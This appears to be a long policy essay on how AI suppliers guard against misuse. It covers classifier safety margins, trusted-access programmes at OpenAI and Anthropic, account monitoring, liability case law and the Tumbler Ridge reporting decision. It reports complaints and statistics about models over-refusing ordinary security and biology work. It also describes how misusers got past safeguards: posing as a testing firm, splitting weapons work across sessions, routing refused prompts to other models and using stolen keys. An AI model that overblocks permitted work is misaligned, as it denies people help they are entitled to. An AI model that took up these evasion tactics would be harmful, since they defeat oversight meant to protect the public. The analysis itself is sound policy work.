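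It also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic calls this the "safety margin", and it means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more harmful requests that a classifier might otherwise misjudge. It also means someone who gets slightly past the classifier will probably reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because it wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly.

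Complaints had begun before that. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports in April 2026 from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users said the safeguards had flagged ordinary software development, structural biology and teaching material on cybersecurity. Thirty reports is a small number for a popular product, but most people who get a mistaken refusal probably don't report it.

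Fable 5 provoked stronger reactions. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, wrote that it rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. The security researcher Matt Suiche said that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. A user who follows good engineering practice would then get a weaker model. Suiche still defended the overall approach, according to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch story. He thought it better to start with strict limits and relax them than to let dangerous requests through by accident.

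Anthropic largely agreed with the complaints. It had said at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it was working to reduce false positives. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports the company's early finding that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model. That overall figure is less reassuring for security researchers, since many other users presumably never ask about security.

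The wide margin may also have made Fable 5 look less secure than it was, because once a supplier blocks a harmless task, any way of getting the model to do it counts as a bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic says that Amazon's method reached only tasks inside the safety margin, which it had blocked out of caution. Anthropic responded with a stricter classifier, so programmers lost more routine help.

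In biology, by contrast, Anthropic has relaxed its restrictions. It initially blocked almost all requests because dangerous and valuable work can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for instance, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. In August Anthropic introduced a new classifier after rewriting its rules for what to allow and block, describing harmless uses in much more detail and asking outside experts for comments. In its tests, the change reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

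Users can now get more help from Fable 5 with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how many harmful requests either version misses. Any loss of safety is therefore harder to judge than the clear benefit to honest users. One would expect this result from judging tasks, since better rules can stop blocking requests that were never really ambiguous, but professional research still looks the same whoever is doing it.

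### What the answer adds

A supplier can ask how much its help would add to what a misuser could get elsewhere, rather than whether the task could be harmful. AI companies call this added advantage "uplift". Anthropic applies this test to finding software flaws. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, but wants to let the model find the rest, because defenders gain more than attackers from learning about flaws that anyone could discover.

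Considering whether other models could do the same task avoids some pointless refusals. Anthropic was unimpressed by Amazon's example because weaker models could do the same. But this test is difficult to apply in advance, because a classifier has to estimate whether other models could find a flaw that perhaps nobody has found yet.

The answer also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found it before then would have greatly helped attackers, but every scanner detects it today. In June Anthropic predicted that other companies could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months. If they do, the test will give more reason to remove restrictions from Fable 5, even though attacks will be no less harmful. If all suppliers follow this reasoning, their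 restrictions will end up about as strict as those of the least careful company with a comparable model.

Uplift is hard to measure, even in biology, where researchers have tried to measure it directly. *Misalignment or misuse* cites two studies that compared groups planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Neither found a significant difference in how workable the plans were. The paper also cites company evaluations from 2025 that found more evidence of an advantage. By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Uplift also depends on the user, since an explanation that adds nothing for a virologist may help a beginner a great deal.

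Agents are also difficult to judge because much of what they provide is labour. Anyone can write a fake review or report a post, so an agent adds almost nothing by doing it once but a lot by doing it all day, especially if it works faster than a person and costs almost nothing to run. A supplier that compares only information or skill will overlook this, so it should also count the hours of work the agent saves.

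The test favours helping with a request for one van and one route, because an attacker could easily manage without the agent. But if the user says the van is for driving into a crowd, the supplier should refuse, however little its help would add. Refusing in that case does not affect honest users, and it may give someone a chance to intervene.

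## Checking who the user is and what they do over time

When a supplier can't tell from a request whether it comes from a hired security tester or a thief, it can check who the user is. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began to offer trusted access, which gives verified users help that their models don't give other users.

A supplier might want to know who a user is, whether they are authorised to do what they ask, and what they intend, each of which needs different evidence. A passport can show that a security tester is who they claim to be. A signed contract can show that a bank has agreed to let the tester attack its network, though not anyone else's. No document shows what the tester will do with a flaw after finding it.

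OpenAI's scheme treats authorisation and intent separately. It prohibits dual-use security work "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A member who has passed the identity check can still break the rule in any of these ways.

A criminal can even have an honest professional record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who stole data from companies and extorted them. The attacker also claimed that two of the victims had paid them $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws through official programmes. Such payments would look like good evidence of legitimate work, and Anthropic's scheme is open to people who earn them.

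Identity checks are still useful because they make it harder for a banned user to open another account under a false name, and people who have given their real names may fear prosecution. But a supplier can learn about intent from the check only if misusers fail it more often than honest users do, and an attacker with a clean record would pass, as would the caterer.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

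OpenAI launched its scheme on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it promised verified users fewer refusals, though clearly malicious work such as stealing passwords would remain off limits.

An individual now joins as follows:

1. The applicant, who must be at least 18, provides a government identity document. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that a company called Persona runs the check and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.
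2. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the person could contribute to security.
3. The new member protects the account with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device. OpenAI has required this since 1 September. Members without one return to standard access.
4. The member switches on the extra permissions when they need them. Some safeguards still apply.

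OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses varied by level of access in May. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to find out-of-date software. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender but declined to run it against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, ran it.

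This partly solves the problem of identical requests, because the supplier can answer the same words differently for different people. But the example prompt contains no evidence that the website's owner had agreed to the test, so the supplier has to rely on its earlier vetting and the customer's promise to follow the rules. When approved security companies work for clients, OpenAI's safeguards can also include a defined scope for each test, logging and human oversight, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

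In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking fixes. Daybreak Red is for advanced work, such as simulated attacks, and only organisations can apply for it. By the end of November, reduced refusals on the GPT-6.2 models also required Red approval, and the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, required a separate approval.

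### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026. At first, verification had a single level and applied to the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It could unlock dual-use work such as exploiting flaws, but not work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware (Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*).

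On 6 October the company introduced three tiers and added its more capable Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the differences:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
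| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data or devices, and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose.

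A small security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access would go through these steps:

1. An administrator verifies their own identity with a photo document and perhaps a live selfie, and provides the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
2. The firm shows that it does this kind of work. A recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published flaw is enough. Without one, the firm needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.
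3. The firm attests that it has security measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices.
4. Anthropic makes its decision. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits.
5. The administrator gives access to particular employees. The firm must apply separately before using the model in work for clients.

Companies that test their own systems must also confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. This is a weak check on authorisation because it relies on a general promise instead of a document for each test.

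Anthropic also considers who an applicant works for. It explained in October that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where a government could force a member to hand over access. This somewhat resembles the Entity List, except that a private company decides. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

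### Enrolment and results

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. There seems to be no equivalent figure for Anthropic's programme. The closest is for Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Anthropic's Mythos models. It grew from roughly 50 partners in April to about 200 in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Its members are moving to Specialized Access.

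There is some evidence that these schemes help defenders. CyberScoop reported in June that Mythos Preview had uncovered more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about two months, but we can't tell from that figure how many were repaired. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, some security experts think many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit.

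There is much less evidence that the schemes prevent misuse. Anthropic's September report covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one of them, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. We would expect this if restricting access worked, but it could also have other explanations: Fable was open to the public behind strict safeguards, both models were available for only part of that period, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected. It would help to know how many verified members each company has removed for misuse, but neither seems to have published this.

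### When almost everyone is a legitimate user

Trusted access suits cybersecurity because few people need a working exploit, and many of those who do have certificates, employers or credit for finding vulnerabilities. People with a legitimate need for a van and a route have no similar credentials. The caterer might have a food business registration, but a family moving house or a band going to a concert would have no relevant document. If even 1% of honest users in the earlier example lacked the right paperwork, the check would block about 100,000 sessions, and for route planning nearly everyone would lack it.

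Another approach is to give users the finished result without letting them direct the model. In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. The approach works because a repair is more useful to a defender than to an attacker. It wouldn't help in the van example, where the finished result is the booking the attacker wants.

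Verification could still help when agents use everyday abilities at an unusual scale. A supplier could let anyone's agent send a few messages or fill in a few forms, but ask for a business registration before it does so thousands of times. Most users would never reach the limit, and those who did would often be companies that could easily identify themselves.

### Watching the whole account

A supplier that keeps records can also look for patterns across weeks of activity. Three cases in Anthropic's September report show what such patterns can reveal.

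One user, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, asked Claude to find suppliers, request prices and draft tender documents. Anthropic describes these requests as "individually mundane", but the user had also written briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. This is close to the problem of the caterer and the attacker, because the requests required only ordinary abilities and the evidence of the user's purpose was elsewhere in the account.

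In another case, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who had been told that everyone was human. The instructions to the model looked like ordinary role play, and no single conversation revealed how the company was making money from the deception.

A group in Yemen hid its purpose more deliberately, splitting its work on guided weapons across sessions so that no single session showed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

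A longer record can make the supplier's flags more accurate. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, and a suspicious pattern appears in the histories of half of all misusers but only one in 10,000 honest users. (These numbers are also invented.) Among 10 million accounts, the supplier would flag 50 misusers and about 1,000 honest users, so nearly 5% of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.1% for the single-session detector. On the earlier figures, that rate would justify a ban but not a report to the police.

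An attacker can avoid this kind of monitoring by opening a new account, and someone who needs only one van and one route has little reason to build up a history. A clean record is also weak evidence of innocence. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group developing a swarm of attack drones, and eight of those accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

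In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* explains that the attackers pretended to be a cybersecurity firm testing its defences, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

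Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the investigation to the company's Threat Intelligence team, which looks into real cases of misuse. Anthropic's records showed what the accounts had requested and what the agent had done, but the company had to infer who was behind the accounts. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", a judgement based on evidence that outsiders mostly can't examine.

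Trusted access would have required the attackers to provide evidence for their story. A government could probably meet Anthropic's conditions for a small testing firm by registering a company, hiring two certified testers and waiting a year. But it would lose that investment if Anthropic caught and banned the company, whereas a false claim in a prompt requires no investment.

### Biologists under suspicion

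Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. In one case, in May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was planned for a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found that the request had come through a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The other cases involved bird flu, relatives of the smallpox virus, and toxins.

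Anthropic knew what the researchers had asked for and that they, or the resellers they used, had hidden their locations. One researcher had also told Claude to keep the identities of toxins vague in progress reports. Anthropic inferred that some of the experiments had gone beyond planning. In the bird flu case, for example, the labels on the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

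Anthropic didn't know what the research was for. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It points out that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. Even a perfect test of the user's intentions would miss the danger in a programme like that.

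Some of the grounds for suspicion were weak. Any scientist in a country without access to Claude has to hide their location to use it, whatever they study. Military institutes also develop vaccines. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Affiliation may be a reason to investigate, but a supplier that banned people for it alone would mostly stop harmless work.

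Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its rules on location, so it didn't have to decide whether the research was malicious. Banning the operator of the reseller platform had limited effect. The operator was back within days, and later sent the prompts Claude would refuse to more permissive models. Safeguards were more effective in the bird flu case, where they limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help.

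Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biology capabilities. This would help ordinary researchers whom the classifiers now block. But some of the suspected researchers had the backing of credible institutions, so Anthropic would still have to decide which institutions and governments to trust.

### Privacy and exclusion

Members of these schemes give up some privacy, because they hand over identity documents and Anthropic generally requires the supplier to keep records of what they do. Outside companies that handle customer data can also leak it. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company, exposed the names and email addresses of OpenAI customers.

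Monitoring can also cover people who never agreed to it. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic received sensitive data from people who thought they were using a different company's model.

Suppliers can reduce the loss of privacy and still keep records. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on systems they control, though this option wasn't generally available in early December. It seems fair to ask security testers to give up some privacy in exchange for help writing exploits, but requiring a passport for everyday requests such as directions would be much harder to justify.

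Independent researchers have a different complaint, because neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers. A skilled researcher working alone may therefore get less help than a junior employee of a large firm. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for access and argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin had told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

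The lowest tier can be quick to join. AppSec Santa (2026) is a first-hand account by a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Anthropic admits it will decline some eligible applicants, who can reapply after seven days. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, including volunteers who maintain free software.

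Subsidies don't help someone whose problem is a lack of institutional backing. Both companies could let individuals qualify for more access with the kind of evidence Anthropic already accepts from small firms, such as certificates and credited discoveries. The companies would lose the protection of an employer's security controls, but could compensate by limiting which systems each researcher may test.

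### Insiders and stolen accounts

A verified employee can turn malicious after passing every check. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by capping the number of users in its higher tiers and requiring those users to pass background checks. A background check can reveal a criminal record but not a plan the employee has kept secret, so suppliers have good reason to keep monitoring verified users.

Someone else can also take over a trusted account. One criminal in Anthropic's September report used a stolen API key, a code that lets software use a model, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must replace their keys at least every seven days, which would have shortened that period. From 15 December, members with Defense Access can no longer use long-lived keys. OpenAI's hardware passkeys stop a thief from logging in with only a stolen password.

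Identity checks don't help much once an attacker controls a tool that is already logged in. If hackers took over a bank's internal AI tool, for example, an identity check would only confirm that the tool belonged to the bank. A monitor that compared the tool's behaviour with its usual work would be more likely to detect a problem.

### Models that no provider can monitor

A supplier can't check or monitor people who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. When OpenAI launched its scheme, it expected many models with strong cybersecurity abilities, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. Its later action plan said that such abilities were "unlikely to remain concentrated" in a few American companies for long.

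People who misuse AI models already combine them. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences also ran another model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher's account, but it could not switch off the other model.

The best reply is that restrictions give defenders time. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable, and those repairs will still work once attackers catch up. The delay may be short, since Anthropic forecast in June that other companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months. Even a few months are valuable if defenders use them to install repairs, but much less so if they only list flaws.

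This reply doesn't apply to route planning. Free software has done that for years, so restricting the newest agents would give nobody a head start.

### Letting websites identify agents

An agent on a private computer still has to deal with websites, shops and banks, which could do some of the screening. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that AI systems carry identifiers that the people and organisations they deal with could check. An identifier might show which system is acting, who is responsible for it, and whether it has been involved in earlier incidents. A website could then accept the agent, limit what it does or turn it away. A bank, for instance, might accept payments only from agents linked to a verified customer.

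An agent can attach a cryptographic signature to its requests, which the website checks against a public key. This makes the agent's identity hard to forge. It helps the authorities trace an agent after something goes wrong and lets a website block one that has caused trouble, but it doesn't reveal what the user intends.

An agent can also leave out its identifier and imitate a person using a browser. Websites would therefore have to treat unidentified automation with suspicion, which would inconvenience honest people who run open models. Identifiers could make it easier to track someone across the internet. To limit this tracking, the agent could prove that a verified person is responsible for it without revealing the person's name to every website.

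Adoption is at an early stage. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, and Visa announced a system in October 2025 to help shops recognise approved shopping agents. Mobile ID World's *OpenAI Adds Smartphone Passkeys and Custom YubiKeys for ChatGPT Account Protection* reports that the company Proof has joined the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, to work on identity standards for AI agents. Websites and banks do not yet seem to have a common standard or to require one.

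Even a universal standard would add little to the security of a van rental. The company would learn which agent made the booking and perhaps on whose behalf, but it already asks for the customer's driving licence.

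## What a supplier owes when its product is misused

Some misuse will get past every check, and the victims may want the supplier to pay. American courts have heard similar claims against suppliers of video recorders, guns, social media and internet access, and the Supreme Court has mostly rejected them. Its decisions depended on how much each company knew and whether it meant to help the wrongdoers. An agent's supplier can usually know more than those companies did, and the agent itself carries out more of the misuse than their products did.

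### Degrees of knowledge

A supplier can be aware of misuse, or involved in it, to different degrees:

- General knowledge: the supplier knows that some users misuse its product but not which ones. Every van rental company knows that a few renters have attacked crowds.
- Specific knowledge: the supplier knows that a particular user is misusing the product or plans to. A rental clerk has this knowledge if a customer says what the van is for.
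- Intent to help: the supplier wants the misuse to succeed and acts to bring it about, like a clerk who hears the plan and recommends a heavier van.

A company can't always escape liability by choosing not to learn about misuse. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that patent law treats "willful blindness" as knowledge. Willful blindness requires believing that wrongdoing is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness isn't enough. Similarly, under export rules, an exporter who is aware that a forbidden use is highly probable counts as knowing about it.

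### From video recorders to internet access

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios argued that Sony was responsible when customers used its Betamax video recorder to copy programmes illegally. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Ochoa recounts that the justices had first voted five to four against Sony, until Sandra Day O'Connor reconsidered. The Court's test doesn't require most of a product's uses to be lawful, so route planning or any other benign capability would pass easily.

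A supplier loses that protection if it encourages the misuse. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against companies whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service known for music piracy, and their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more. They had also made no attempt to filter out pirated files, but the Court said this alone would not have made them liable.

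The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, that is, for knowingly giving it substantial help. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money but did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and the family had identified no legal duty to cut off customers who used a communications service for illegal ends.

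Parts of that reasoning are less reassuring for an agent's supplier. The Court noted that nobody had alleged that the attacker used the companies' platforms to plan the attack. It also said that courts often weigh knowledge and assistance together, so stronger proof of one can make up for weaker proof of the other. An agent that finds a crowd, books a van and plans the route gives far more help with a particular attack than a website that hosts propaganda.

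In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused seven American gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not named those dealers or shown that the manufacturers knew who they were, and the guns reached dealers through independent distributors. Kagan wrote that an ordinary merchant does not become liable for every criminal misuse of its goods just by knowing that some will occur.

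Kagan contrasted this with a 1943 case in which the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales. It had sold one small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed, offered him special discounts, and kept selling after the authorities warned that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. Morphine has legitimate uses, but no ordinary practice could explain those quantities. Unusual volume could be similar evidence against an agent's supplier, for instance if it offered a bulk discount to a customer who used its model to run thousands of fake dating profiles.

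The most recent ruling went furthest in protecting suppliers. Sony's music company and other copyright owners sued the internet provider Cox, to which they had sent 163,148 notices over about two years identifying connections used for piracy. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. It said, however, that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

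On 25 March 2026, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the internet provider Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. According to the majority opinion, contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough.

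Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought this rule too generous. She wrote that it would let a provider sell a connection, without liability, to a customer who admitted that another company had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, in which courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person, may be liable even without wanting the shooting to happen. In her view, Cox was not liable because it knew which connection people had used for piracy but not which person in the house, café or dormitory was responsible.

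Ochoa adds that the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further involvement with a video recorder after selling it, but a service provider keeps dealing with its customers and can cut one off after learning what that customer is doing. This objection applies even more strongly to agents.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that *Cox* will make copyright suits against AI companies harder to win too. But the ruling interprets copyright law, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent helps someone injure people.

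### Negligence and the rented van

The violence cases were about whether a supplier knowingly helped. Victims can also sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, without proving that the supplier wanted harm. Mexico couldn't rely on negligence alone because a 2005 federal law protects gun manufacturers from most suits over criminal misuse. AI companies do not appear to have comparable protection.

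The closest negligence claim is negligent entrustment, under which someone who supplies an object can be liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to an obviously drunk driver. "Reason to know" is a much lower standard than intent, but it still depends on evidence about a particular person.

American law already applies roughly this standard to rented vehicles. Some states used to make a vehicle's owner pay for harm caused by anyone who drove it with permission, so a rental company could owe money for a crash it could not have prevented. In 2005 Congress passed the Graves Amendment, which ended this liability for businesses that rent or lease vehicles, unless the business itself was negligent or committed a crime. Most courts have allowed negligent entrustment claims under that exception.

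A company that rents a van to an attacker with a valid licence and a believable story isn't liable merely because it owns the van. It could be liable if the clerk had just heard the attacker threaten a crowd.

It isn't clear that courts would extend negligent entrustment from physical objects to an online service. Victims would also have to show that the supplier's carelessness contributed to the harm, which is difficult if the attacker could have planned the attack with a paper map. Courts also sometimes treat a deliberate crime by the user as relieving the supplier of liability, though usually not when the risk of that crime is what made it careless to supply the product.

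### Why an agent's supplier is different

The table compares what each kind of supplier can typically learn about a misuser and do about it.

| Supplier | What it can learn | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a video recorder | That some buyers copy illegally | Almost nothing |
| Gun manufacturer | That some dealers sell to traffickers | Press distributors to drop those it can identify |
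| Social media company | Which accounts post illegal material | Remove the posts or the account |
| Internet provider | Which connection people used | Warn the subscriber or end the service |
| Van rental company | Who the customer is and how they behave | Very little once the van has gone |
| Supplier of a hosted agent | The account, the request and each step | Refuse, pause or stop the task |

The supplier of a hosted agent has more information and control than any of the others. The majority in *Cox* noted that internet providers can't directly control how people use their connections. An agent's supplier does have that control over its agent, and its product carries out the steps. If a user tells the agent that the van is for driving into a crowd, and the agent books it anyway, the supplier would have trouble arguing that it wasn't involved.

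The supplier might still argue that nobody at the company read the conversation. Courts have not settled whether a company knows what only its software has processed. In a negligence case, it would be reasonable to ask what a careful supplier's monitoring would have caught, because otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by automating everything.

Not every AI developer is in this position. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see or stop later use, so it resembles Sony after it sold a recorder. One that sells access to businesses that build their own agents may know little about the final users, like a gun manufacturer that sells through distributors.

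In the original van example, though, even a supplier that monitors every step has only general knowledge. A court that held it liable would in effect make it pay for every attack that involves route planning.

A rule based on knowledge also puts a company that looks for misuse at greater risk of liability than one that keeps no records, because looking makes it more likely to acquire specific knowledge. Since 1998, copyright law has tried to correct this by protecting internet companies from some claims if they meet certain conditions, including adopting a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor objected that *Cox* makes this protection pointless for internet providers, because they no longer have much liability to fear.

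Lawmakers could offer agent suppliers a similar bargain, protecting those that monitor sensibly and act on what they find. This protection would encourage monitoring only if suppliers that did neither faced a real risk of being held liable.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

After cutting off a misuser's access, a supplier still has to decide whether to warn someone. In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it without telling the police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the 18-year-old suspected of owning the account killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

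OpenAI has confirmed the ban and its decision not to alert the authorities. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police confirmed the company contacted them after the shooting. The account of what happened inside OpenAI comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says that some of them wanted to contact the police and that OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

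OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, but the published versions of that threshold differ. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Edelson quotes a policy that requires a risk to be "imminent and credible". A believable plan with no date would meet the first version but not the second.

OpenAI has since changed its position. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that the company told the Canadian government it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. The attacker also had a second account, so banning one did not necessarily end their access. Canadian ministers had met OpenAI's representatives earlier that week and called the meeting "disappointing".

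Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026). Eby had already proposed a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user.

American rulings on aiding and abetting would do little to help the victims' families even if they applied in Canada, because OpenAI stopped serving the account it had flagged. The harder question is whether OpenAI owed a warning to people with whom it had no relationship. It had information about a particular user, but says it did not know of a credible or imminent plan.

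Hindsight can make the decision look worse than it was. We can't tell whether OpenAI's threshold was unreasonable without knowing how many other users it had banned over similar conversations and how many of them went on to hurt anyone. If it had banned thousands and only one did, even a careful reviewer might have made the same choice. But the reported disagreement among employees suggests that this account stood out, and when a case divides a company's own reviewers, the company could at least ask the police for advice without naming the user.

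### When to warn the police

On the invented figures used earlier, a police report is justified only if the probability of misuse is at least 29%. If the report might prevent a mass shooting that would do ten times as much harm, that threshold falls to about 4%. A supplier should therefore report a possible mass shooting on weaker evidence than a possible assault.

How soon an attack may happen should mainly affect the kind of response. If it may happen tonight, the police need to know immediately. If there is a credible plan for next year, the supplier has time to gather more evidence, but the extra time doesn't justify only banning the account, especially since a ban prevents the supplier from seeing what the user does next.

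Even a 4% threshold would exclude most violent conversations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 users describe violence in disturbing detail and two of them later attack someone. A report on any one of the 1,000 would have only a 0.2% chance of being right, so reviewers would need further evidence, such as a named target or an attempt to get a weapon.

Mistaken reports can do serious harm. Edelson notes OpenAI's argument that too many referrals could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced, and Waymo's call about teenagers with toy guns ended with police pointing real guns. People frightened by their own violent thoughts may also stop discussing them with a chatbot that might have encouraged them to get help. These are good reasons to set a high threshold for reporting, but when the evidence is strong, preventing eight deaths matters much more than avoiding distress.

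American law places a duty to warn on only a few groups. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger. An AI company may have neither advantage, though it has a written record of everything the user typed.

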